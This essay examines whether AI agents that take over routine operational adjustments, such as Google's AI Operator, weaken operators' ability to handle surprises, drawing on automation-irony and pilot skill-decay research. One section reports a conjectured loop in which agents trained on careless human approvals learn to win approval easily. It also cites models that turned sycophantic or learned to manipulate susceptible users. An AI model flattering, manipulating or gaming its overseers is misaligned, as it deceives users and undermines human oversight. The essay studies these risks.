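# How AI agents that absorb everyday adjustments affect operators' capacity to adapt

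## What is adaptive capacity, and which adjustments do AI agents take over?

Hospitals, aircraft, power plants and online services depend on operators, the people responsible for keeping a running system working, such as nurses, doctors, pilots, control-room staff and on-call engineers. Much of their work isn't described in any procedure. A nurse borrows a pump from the next ward because the one in the room is broken. An engineer postpones a software update because traffic is unusually heavy that evening. These everyday adjustments are small changes that fit planned work to the conditions people find. AI agents have begun to make some of them. These agents are systems built on a language model that carry out multi-step work with tools and choose their own next steps.

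Making small adjustments may also help operators stay able to cope with surprises, which are events that no plan, procedure, training or automation covered. If so, an organisation that hands these adjustments to an agent could run more smoothly on most days but do worse on the rare days when a surprise occurs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial automation in 1983. Much of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from resilience engineering, a school of safety research that grew up in the 2000s and studies how people and organisations keep systems working despite surprises.

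### Why plans never quite fit

Resilience engineers start from a gap between two descriptions of the same job. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on patient safety (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), calls them "work as imagined", which is what the people who write procedures think should happen under normal conditions, and "work as done", which is what happens on the ward. The white paper traces the faith in work as imagined to early twentieth-century scientific management, which broke factory tasks into steps, timed them and looked for the best method. This approach suited production lines, but emergency department staff have to adjust how they work, because they would have almost no time left for care if they read and applied all fifty or more pages of a guideline every time somebody came in with a headache.

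Conventional safety management tries to find and remove the causes of failures. If an operation fails once in 10,000 times, safety managers study that failure and rarely study the other 9,999 cases. Hollnagel and colleagues argue that those cases go right because people adjust their work to the conditions, and that the same adjustments occasionally cause failures. On that view, a manager who tries to eliminate variation will also eliminate some of the adjustments that make the work succeed.

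The physician Richard Cook made a similar point in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998). He wrote that complex systems always run with some of their parts broken, and that they keep running because they contain backups and because people can make them work. Practitioners move resources to where they expect demand, arrange ways to retreat if something goes wrong, and watch for early signs of trouble. Often they use a well-rehearsed routine, but sometimes they have to invent something new.

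Plans often fail to fit conditions in hospitals. In *Operational Failures Detected by Frontline Acute Care Nurses*, hospital nurses each recorded every breakdown in the systems around them for ten shifts. They logged 27,298 breakdowns over 4,497 shifts, or about six per shift, and problems with equipment and supplies were the most frequent. The rate did not differ by hospital size, teaching status or type of unit, which suggests that the problem is not limited to hospitals in difficult circumstances. The study did not count the adjustments that followed, but a nurse with a patient waiting usually has to do something about a missing pump.

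Hollnagel and colleagues say that well-engineered systems, such as those in aviation, mining and manufacturing, need little adjustment, so a finding about pilots may not carry over to nurses. Not every adjustment helps, either. Tucker (2019), in *When do Workarounds Help or Hurt Patient Outcomes?*, found that on nursing units with few operational failures, more workarounds were associated with more pressure injuries (bedsores). On such units, a workaround may bypass a process that was there for a reason. The finding is a correlation, but it is reason not to assume that every adjustment an agent takes over was worth making.

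### The potential to change how one works

In *Resilience is a Verb* (2018), the systems engineer David Woods defines adaptive capacity as the potential to adjust how one works in order to handle future changes. This potential exists before it is needed, so it can't be judged from today's results, which may not have required any. It also doesn't require constant change. A crew that sticks to its plan through a difficult night may have plenty of adaptive capacity, so long as it keeps checking whether the plan still fits and could depart from it. Woods's model case is space shuttle mission control, whose staff became skilled at handling anomalies while expecting that the next one would match none of those they had practised.

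Woods argues that every system needs some of this capacity because resources are finite and conditions keep changing, so any plan, procedure or piece of automation has limits. Systems differ in how they behave when events push them past those limits. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, an earlier piece by Woods from 2016, describes two opposites: brittleness, a sudden collapse of performance at the limit, and graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch beyond it by bringing in new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. Emergency departments show graceful extensibility when they change how they work as patient numbers climb, in the extreme case after a mass-casualty event.

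Within its normal limits, a brittle system can look as good as one that can stretch beyond them, and may look better. Woods argues that as organisations tune their systems for efficiency and connect them more tightly, average performance rises, but so does the proportion of failures that are large collapses. He says more of these collapses would happen if people were not constantly catching trouble early.

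Organisations do not see operators making these adjustments because of what Woods calls the fluency law, which says that well-adapted activity looks easy and so hides how hard the demands were. A manager sees a quiet shift and concludes that the shift was easy. Record-keeping makes this worse. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) point out that aviation collects large volumes of data on failures and errors but lacks data on the behaviour that makes routine flights succeed. Analysts implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and some have used that figure to justify future aircraft with a much smaller human role, or none, but it leaves out every flight on which a pilot's adjustment prevented trouble.

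The claim that people's small adjustments keep systems safe is plausible but hard to check. The fluency law, which holds that good adjustment leaves no trace, is convenient for proponents of this claim because it explains why their evidence is thin. But if the law is right, a lack of traces is not evidence for or against the claim.

### Expertise, judgment and slack

Adaptive capacity has several components, and handing work to an agent may not affect them all in the same way. The argument about AI agents concerns three of them.

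Expertise is knowledge of how a particular system behaves and how it breaks. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026), a paper on software that repairs itself, gives an example from on-call engineering. An engineer who has met a type of fault before recognises its symptoms and goes straight to the likely cause, while a newcomer has to work the problem out from first principles. Organisations can lose expertise through skill decay, when people lose a skill they no longer use, or through non-acquisition, when newcomers never form the skill because they don't get the work that used to teach it. Cook notes that even without AI, organisations' need to put their few experts on the hardest work today conflicts with their need to develop expertise for later.

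Practised judgment is the ability to tell whether a familiar action is right in the present circumstances. Google's engineers sometimes "drain" a cell, taking a group of machines out of the system that distributes traffic so that other machines carry the load. *AI in SRE*, a Google white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, notes that this may be low-risk under normal conditions and high-risk during a regional peak in demand. An engineer therefore needs to judge when to drain a cell as well as know how to do it.

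Slack is spare time, people, attention or equipment that an organisation can call on when demand rises. A fire commander who sends every crew into a burning building has nobody left if fire breaks out on the other side, so commanders try to hold a crew back. Woods calls a system saturated when current events have used up all its capacity to respond, and even a highly skilled team can fail in that state.

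A team's free time and its knowledge of the system can change in opposite directions. For example, an agent that clears routine alerts might give the team more free hours while its members slowly forget how the system fails.

### What the agents now do

Woods wrote in 2018 that catching trouble outside the standard plans was a fundamentally human capability, however much technology assisted. Google's recent accounts of its operations describe software doing a fair amount of this work. The company's site reliability engineers keep services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube running. In *AI in SRE*, an article introducing the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser describe a chain of agents. The first detects unusual behaviour and raises an alert, and another groups the alerts and adds context. Autonomous alert handlers then deal with many of the problems, which should leave engineers with far fewer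 alerts to review. Other agents update the playbooks (written instructions for incidents), prepare handover notes for the next engineer, and draft the postmortem, the report on what went wrong. Writing a postmortem is also one of the ways an engineer works out what happened, although all three tasks look clerical.

The white paper goes into more detail on an agent called AI Operator, the first responder to production alerts:

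1. It takes in the alert and runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents.
2. It forms and tests hypotheses about the cause, then selects a fix.
3. For minor incidents it applies the fix itself. For critical operations an engineer must first accept it.
4. It waits for a set period. If the alert has not cleared, it investigates again and tries something else.
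5. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its safe limits, it passes the incident to an engineer along with the history of its investigation.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents. It can choose only among approved tools, such as ones that move traffic or add capacity. A separate safety system checks each action against the time of day, ongoing deployments and other active incidents, and can send it to an engineer for approval if the risk looks high. Software therefore also handles some of the judgment about when to drain a cell.

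Automated repair is much older than this. In 2011 Facebook described a system called Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR). When a hard drive failed in a web server, FBAR ran a series of small programs in a fixed order. One confirmed and classified the damage, and another took the server out of service and flagged it for a new part. After a technician swapped the drive, FBAR checked the machine and returned it to service. Facebook estimated that FBAR did the work of about 200 full-time administrators. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a 2016 book chapter, describes scripts that paired each test of a new cluster of machines with a prepared fix. If a fix failed several times, the script stopped and notified somebody.

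In both of these older systems, an engineer decided beforehand which fix went with which fault. Cases that did not match the rule, or in which the rule did not work, went back to a person, and those were the cases that called for adjustment. AI Operator looks for another fix when its first one fails. It therefore takes over part of the work that rule-following automation left to people, which is the main reason to consider AI agents separately from older automation.

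Google may not be typical, since the published research, at least, mostly concerns agents that gather evidence or give advice. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 language-model systems for running online services and classified them by what their evaluations had tested. Fourteen only gave advice, six could gather evidence but change nothing, and two could alter the running system, both within a restricted set of actions. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison of outcomes in live service.

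Even an agent with no power to change anything can diagnose faults, and recognising a fault from its symptoms was the example of expertise above. An agent's permission to act is therefore a poor measure of how much practice people lose. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* describes current agents as starting each incident with no memory of earlier ones and discarding what they worked out afterwards. When such an agent does the diagnosis, the engineer gets no practice and the agent retains nothing for the next incident. Not all agents work this way. Google has built a system that extracts lessons from past incidents and supplies them to its agents.

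### The question, and the comparison it needs

The question is whether operators who hand their everyday adjustments to AI agents handle surprises worse than they would if they still made those adjustments themselves. Results from ordinary days cannot answer this. Papapanagiotou and colleagues credit AI-built investigation dashboards with cutting the average time to contain an incident by roughly 44%, but that figure covers only the incidents the dashboards support. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) distinguishes between people and AI together becoming better at handling disruption and their becoming better only at routine operation.

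The answer also depends on whether the agent can still handle the work. If the surprise disables the agent or is beyond its limits, the relevant measure is unaided performance (how well people do the task without the agent), and the fair comparison is with similar people who never handed the work over. If the agent keeps working, the comparison is between the team with its agent and the same team before it had one. A team could perform better with its agent than it did before, yet worse than those similar people when the agent fails.

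In many workplaces, the baseline for measuring an AI agent's effect is work that was already partly automated. New engineers at Google once learned how a service worked by setting it up in new clusters, which Google describes as a natural and useful training tool. Scripts took over much of that work long before language models could do it. An engineer who struggles with a surprise today may lack practice that disappeared years ago, so researchers who blame an agent for the difficulty have to show how much the agent added to it.

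Google's own publications disagree about how much this matters. The 2016 chapter repeats a warning from aviation and industry that as automation covers more of operators' daily work, they lose fluency and an accurate picture of the system. The newer white paper calls it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills artificially when they do not scale, and recommends that engineers design the limits within which agents act. Whether that advice is sound depends largely on how often people will still have to step in by hand and what they will need to know when they do. For now, AI Operator passes the incidents it cannot explain to people.

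## Why would handing over small adjustments weaken people in large surprises?

When an agent passes on an incident it could not explain, the operator may need skills that nobody on the team has used for months. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in process plants where a control system keeps variables such as temperature and pressure on target, while a person monitors it and takes over when something abnormal happens. Designers who regard operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks that the designers could not automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary mix of tasks, sometimes with little support.

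### Bainbridge's argument

Manual skill fades without use. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while beginners make it swing above and below the target. Operators who have only monitored for a long time may have become beginners again, because they have lost their feel for how much to adjust and when. If they take over and the process starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own correction was clumsy. They also usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than normal.

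An accident on a cruise ship closely resembles this description. Strauch recounts it in *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 assessment that borrows Bainbridge's title. A second mate switched off the automated navigation system because the ship was making alarmingly wide turns. The mate's steering made the turns wider, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 people were injured. But the mate did not know that the captain had entered unsuitable settings shortly before, so lost manual skill was at most part of the cause.

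Bainbridge argues that operators who face something unusual have to invent a strategy from what they know about how the process behaves. She claims that people retrieve this knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute, because people understand little of it and remember less. She reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have.

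Operators also need a picture of what the process is doing now. Bainbridge calls this "working storage", and it consists mostly of predictions and decisions that the operator has already worked out. It takes time to build. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do this.

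Monitoring an automated system does not keep operators' understanding of it current. Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens, so an alarm system has to monitor it instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people who controlled a system by hand detected failures better than people who monitored an automated one.

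Automation can hide a fault while it develops. A controller corrects for each change the fault causes, so the readings look steady until the controller reaches its limit. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot kept the aircraft on course with larger and larger corrections, which concealed how far the situation had deteriorated. When it reached its limit, it disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive before the pilots regained control and landed.

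Bainbridge reasoned from earlier research on memory, attention and control rather than from an experiment of her own, and she did not estimate how quickly operators lose any of these abilities. She also reported contrary evidence. In a study by Johannsen and Rouse, pilots planned less deeply when the autopilot was handling abnormal conditions outside the aircraft, such as weather, but they planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, apparently because the autopilot freed them to think.

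Accident rates also fell as automation spread. According to Strauch, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States in 1983, and the last fatal commercial jet accident before his article was in 2013. He credits more reliable equipment, better procedures, stronger oversight and better training, but still considers Bainbridge's problems unresolved. An industry can become safer even while its operators get worse at taking over, if automation makes takeovers rare enough.

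### What changes when an agent clears the alarms

Bainbridge makes an exception for systems where alarms are frequent throughout the day, because their operators get a great deal of experience controlling and thinking about the process as part of their normal work. The most successful systems, which rarely need anybody to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

In many hospitals and online services, automation has been limited and things have gone wrong all the time, so people got practice whether or not anybody had planned it. An AI agent that clears the alarms for them takes that practice away. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on software engineering with agents, recommends that agents automate routine triage and log analysis. It also warns that automation can leave people responsible for the rare, difficult cases without the routine practice that would prepare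 them.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything else only if the parts of the system do not interact. Designers often assume that everything else will stay the same, they note, and Bainbridge did not discuss this assumption explicitly. If making small adjustments is also how people prepare for surprises, an agent that takes over the adjustments will change that preparation too. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how strong such interactions are.

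Some engineers expect the opposite effect. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes agents that repair network faults for Microsoft's cloud service. They resolve more than 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds, and people handle the novel ones. Malik says this lets engineers concentrate on novel failures and improving the system, and that the agents' playbooks preserve knowledge that used to exist only in senior engineers' heads. His evaluation covers the agents' success rate, speed and safety, but not how well the engineers deal with the novel failures.

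### How long the gaps in practice become

An invented example shows how much practice can disappear. Suppose five people share 200 disturbances a month, 2% of them are of one kind, and an agent then starts to clear 90% of every kind.

| | No agent | Agent clears 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances that reach the team each month | 200 | 20 |
| Disturbances of the one kind each month | 4 | 0.4 |
| Disturbances of that kind per person each month | 0.8 | 0.08 |
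| Average gap between encounters for each person | 1.25 months | 12.5 months |

These gaps are averages. If the disturbances arrive at random, the chance that a person meets none of that kind in a year rises from less than 1 in 10,000 to about 38%.

Whether 12.5 months is too long depends on the skill. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) lists some rules that regulators apply. A US airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts every quarter, but they practise certain abnormal events only once a year. The gap in the example is more than four times the pilots' limit, but about the same as the reactor operators' interval for abnormal events. Neither rule was written for diagnosing software faults or finding a spare pump.

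Real agents handle some kinds of disturbance better than others, but the example also assumes that the agent is equally good at all of them. If it clears 99% of one kind, each person meets that kind about once in ten years. If it can't handle another kind at all, people still meet that kind every 1.25 months and have more time for it. People therefore lose practice fastest with the disturbances that the agent handles best. They would need that practice when the agent is unavailable, or when experience with familiar disturbances helps them with unfamiliar ones.

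### Four routes from less practice to a worse response

The simplest explanation is memory. Operators who handle fewer disturbances get less practice recalling what they know and less feedback on whether their fixes work. This can happen even if the agent only gives advice. Bainbridge noted that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and get no practice in being "intelligent". The effect should be clearest for recurring faults, where recognition saves the most time. This explanation would be less likely if engineers who had not handled a fault for a year could diagnose it without the agent as quickly and accurately as colleagues who had handled it last month.

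Operators may also have a poorer picture of the system's current state. If an agent makes twenty changes overnight, the engineer who takes over in the morning is working on a system that has changed since they last saw it. The closest evidence comes from software developers who oversee coding agents. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 of them, and some said they had only a superficial understanding of code they had not written. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code. Both studies are small and rely on self-reports, and writing software is different from keeping it running.

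Not knowing the system's current state is also a different problem from losing a skill. An operator can lack that knowledge on the agent's first day and may be able to rebuild it in half an hour, as Bainbridge's manual operators did before their shifts. A good handover summary from the agent might shorten that time. If operators with such a summary could describe the system's state as accurately, and act as soon, as people who had made the adjustments themselves, the initial gap in their knowledge would matter little.

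Third, people may stop learning where the system is fragile, because small disturbances are often the first sign of a weak point. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* describes experienced on-call engineers as having a mental model of which services depend on which, how they are configured and how they have failed before, and on-call rotations spread this knowledge across the team. Suppose a service keeps running out of memory and an agent restarts it every night. Every restart succeeds, so nobody on the team learns that the service has a flaw that could cause an outage on a busy day. This is the same problem as Bainbridge's hidden fault, except that it lasts weeks instead of minutes.

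An agent could report the pattern, and a team that read the report might learn more than it would have from thirty night-time alerts. Teams may also have had little of this knowledge to begin with. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a survey of developers, infrastructure staff wanted AI to trace failures through layers of configuration that few engineers fully understood. Researchers could test whether using agents reduces teams' knowledge by asking them to predict which parts of their system will fail next and what else would fail with them. If teams with agents predicted as well as comparable teams without them, the concern would be misplaced.

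The last route, non-acquisition, affects newcomers. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a commentary by the software practitioner Friedrichsen, applies Bainbridge's remark about later generations to AI agents. The people who supervise agents today learned the work by doing it, but their successors will not have done it. In the invented example, about 38% of newcomers would finish their first year without meeting the disturbance. A study of experienced staff would miss this effect. If newcomers who trained alongside agents handled an unfamiliar fault without the agent as well as earlier newcomers did at the same stage, that would be evidence against non-acquisition. They might do so if agents teach the work well.

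Managers may increase these losses by paying for less practice. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff and automated checker both look for errors. As the checker improves, additional human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs invests less in skill. In their numerical illustration, a better checker raises detection in normal operation from 86.8% to 99.3%. But when the checker first fails, the organisation with the better checker detects only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for the one with the weaker checker. The gap shrinks to 6 points within ten periods because the organisation starts to rebuild skill at once. These figures follow from numbers Gan and Gan chose, so they show that the effect is possible but are weak evidence of its size. *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026)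 presents a related model in which people build adaptive capacity by exploring.

### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires, such as critical judgment, awareness of the situation and knowledge of the underlying work. The overseer approves one action after another, most of them fine, and gradually stops examining them. This claim is stronger than Bainbridge's, and it challenges developers and regulators, who often propose human oversight as the safeguard against agents' mistakes.

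They add that training could make this worse, through what they call a potential feedback loop:

1. People who oversee agents for a long time become less skilled and less attentive.
2. They approve more of the agents' actions without examining them.
3. Developers treat the approvals as a sign of success and train the agents on them.
4. The agents come to produce whatever wins approval easily, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.
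5. This output gives overseers less reason to think, and they decline further.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. For the first step, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into older automation, studies of other uses of AI such as essay writing, and people's own reports. None of these sources tracks people who oversee agents to see whether their abilities decline over time.

Dhanorkar and colleagues found direct evidence that overseers take shortcuts. The developers they interviewed often assumed that an agent had done what its plan said, or that code was correct because it passed its tests. But people who take a shortcut to save time may still be able to do the full check. Gan and Gan separate three problems that look alike from outside: an expert who has not been following the situation, a reviewer who defers to the machine, and a reviewer whose competence has deteriorated. The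 interviews are evidence of deference but do not show that competence declined.

Not all overseers become passive. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, and found that the developers planned the agents' work carefully and supervised only a few tasks at a time. Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, although The Decoder describes the difference as small. Approving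 less and interrupting more could be a sensible way to use limited attention. It could also mean that users miss problems that don't look unusual, and we can't tell which from the number of interruptions.

The claim that training on approval can distort a model has better support. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these made up only 2% of all users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025)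 reports a milder case, in which a model trained to attract "love" reactions began to say "bye" too often.

All three cases involve chatbot users rather than tired operators approving changes to a running system, and none shows that the distorted output made people worse at judging it. The loop is therefore a conjecture with one well-supported step. It also depends on how much developers train on human approval. Mitchell and colleagues observe that developers are moving towards feedback from other AI systems, and regard this as a further loss of human correction. This shift would also weaken the loop, because careless approvals would influence training less.

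Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't establish that people will fail to adapt. Their proposed remedies, which include regular work without AI, assume that people can keep the necessary skills.

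### Are small adjustments too easy to teach anything?

The weakest step in the extended argument is the one from small adjustments to large surprises. Fetching a pump or restarting a service may teach people nothing they could use in a disaster. Many people who do this work would agree. In *To Copilot and Beyond*, 101 respondents answered open questions about infrastructure and operations. They described tasks such as sorting alerts as toil that they wanted AI to absorb, but they wanted people to keep control over changes to live systems.

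Bainbridge herself gives this objection some support. Citing research on fault diagnosis, she says that training people to recognise faults is not enough to develop the skills for dealing with unknown ones. The same may be true of daily work. An engineer who has cleared the same alert a hundred times is very good at clearing it, but may be no better at handling a fault they have never seen.

Familiarity can even do harm. In 2010 an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in the control room in Edmonton. As Strauch recounts, the operators attributed the alarms to column separation, a break in the flow that can occur where a pipeline rises and falls with the terrain. They followed the procedure for that condition and raised the pressure, which pushed more oil through the rupture. The supervisors they consulted agreed with this diagnosis, and the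 operators kept to it for more than 17 hours, until a company employee at the site told them what had happened. By then, more than 800,000 gallons had spilled.

These operators knew that column separation, a routine disturbance, produced similar alarms, and this led them to the wrong answer. If an agent had dealt with column separations for them, they might have been less ready to assume one. But people who had handled many real column separations might have noticed sooner that this one was not behaving normally. The case doesn't settle which of these would have happened, but it shows that familiarity with routine trouble doesn't always help.

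The best reply to the objection is that making small adjustments can help people handle a surprise even if the adjustments don't resemble it. Bainbridge argued that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. A nurse who has spent the week looking for pumps knows which wards have spares, which would help if forty casualties arrived at once. An engineer who often moves traffic between groups of machines knows how long it normally takes, and so would notice if it took too long. In both cases, the easy work keeps people up to date on what is normal and what is available, even though it doesn't rehearse the emergency.

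If this reply is right, the kind of adjustment matters more than the number. Operators probably learn nothing from closing a duplicate alert, but a fair amount from diagnosing a disturbance and seeing the result. The team in the invented example could lose almost nothing by handing over 180 of its 200 monthly disturbances, or a great deal by handing over the ten that taught its members how the system behaves. Malik therefore can't tell from his 90% figure how much his engineers have lost.

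To test this, researchers would have to have an agent take over different kinds of adjustment from comparable teams, wait some months, then switch the agent off and give every team a fault that none of them had seen. Gan and Gan found no evidence that isolates even the simpler effect of a change in practice on people's later ability to detect a known type of error on their own.

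## What do automated cockpits and control rooms show?

Autopilots and flight computers have done most routine airline flying for decades, and researchers can put pilots in a simulator, switch the automation off and see what they can still do. There is fairly good evidence that skills fade when automation does the work, but much thinner evidence that people whose skills have faded handle surprises worse.

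### Which flying skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) starts from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well. Their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations, got significantly worse.

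Airline pilots, by contrast, fly regularly, and their airlines expect them to check what the automation is doing, so they might keep their skills just by following what it does. To test this, Casner and colleagues asked 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, to fly a simulator with various parts of the automation switched off.

Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised flying with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The flight director is a display that shows the pilot which control movements to make. Even so, the 16 controlled the aircraft reasonably well by hand. On the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases without these aids and in 1 of 48 with full automation. The differences in this phase were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble when the cockpit was partly automated. When they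 abandoned a landing and climbed away, they missed their assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases with the flight director and automatic thrust on, but in only 2 of 32 without them.

The pilots did worse at navigation. They had to navigate by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map, which none of them had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But seven then misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no such error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, which the flight computer normally does for them.

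About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills if they follow along while the automation flies and lose them if they stop paying attention. This may be right, but the pilots reported their thoughts during the same session in which they made the errors, so some of them may just have been less attentive that day.

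The experiment also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. So to conclude that their navigation had got worse, we have to assume that they were once good at it. This is reasonable, since all 16 said they had trained extensively with radio beacons.

### Recent practice matters more than long experience

In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. They flew an approach by hand in a crosswind with one engine shut down, and then had to abandon the landing. All of them had just passed the basic manual-flying elements of their annual licence check, but an examiner rated 22% of them as tolerable and noticeably weak.

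Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots who had spent more of their careers on older, less automated aircraft made somewhat smoother control movements, but did not follow the flight path more accurately. Recent practice made more difference. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the past month held a steadier speed (the correlation with speed variation was −0.44, after adjusting for total hours). Poor speed control is a common factor in accidents that investigators attribute to manual flying. Recent practice did not significantly predict how closely pilots followed the radio beams that guide aircraft to the runway.

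Ebbatson calculated dozens of measures, so a few of the correlations probably arose by chance. It is also unclear which way the causation runs, since pilots have some choice about when to switch off the autopilot, and those who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

Long-haul pilots get few landings regardless of preference, which makes them a useful comparison. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past 30 days, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the test instead of asking for volunteers, who might have been more confident pilots. Although the captains had more than four times as many flying hours, seven of them (26%) went outside the licensing limits for an approach,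 compared with two of the first officers (7%).

But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. Their latest simulator sessions had concentrated on decision-making, while the first officers had practised manual flying. *Flying the Needles* (2016) removes some of these complications by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school.

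These results seem to conflict with the finding that hand-eye skills survive, probably because the studies scored flying differently. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter operationally, such as 300 feet of altitude, while *Flying the Needles* measured average deviation from the ideal path. A pilot's average deviation can grow without any single deviation being large enough to count. However, in *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot.

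The limitation of the fleet comparison that matters more for AI agents is that short-haul pilots also fly highly automated aircraft. The long-haul pilots had less practice mainly because they made fewer flights, so the comparison is good evidence that lack of practice erodes a skill but weak evidence of how much practice automation takes away.

The more recent *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (Halldale, 2025) reports that 30% of pilots at one large airline used the rudder excessively and in repeated swings after disconnecting the autopilot on an approach. This doesn't show a decline either without an earlier figure, or one for pilots who fly by hand more often, to compare it with. Halldale also reports that pilots avoid manual flying because they are afraid of triggering alerts in their airline's flight-monitoring system. If so, they are missing some of the practice they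 could still get despite automation.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar forms

In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working 747 pilots through a set of emergencies in a simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those they had trained for, but that the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways.

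The experiment shows that people can be excellent at a familiar problem and poor at a variation of it. This supports the objection that clearing routine alerts may not prepare an engineer for a new fault. But the experiment tested training and did not compare pilots who used the autopilot a lot with pilots who used it less, so we can't conclude from it whether automation made them worse at handling the unfamiliar versions.

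Some everyday work may also be valuable as practice for recognising emergencies. Geven points out that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its many forms, and that the usual drills give them no chance to learn this. Everyday disturbances vary more than drills do, so people who handle them may learn some of this skill. Varied training could also help, but as Bainbridge recognised, nobody can programme a simulator to produce a fault that nobody has thought of.

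The 2014 experiment came closer to testing automation and surprise together. Casner and colleagues secretly disabled the system that warns pilots about faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| | Lagging altimeter | Skewed heading indicator | No reliable airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
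| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |

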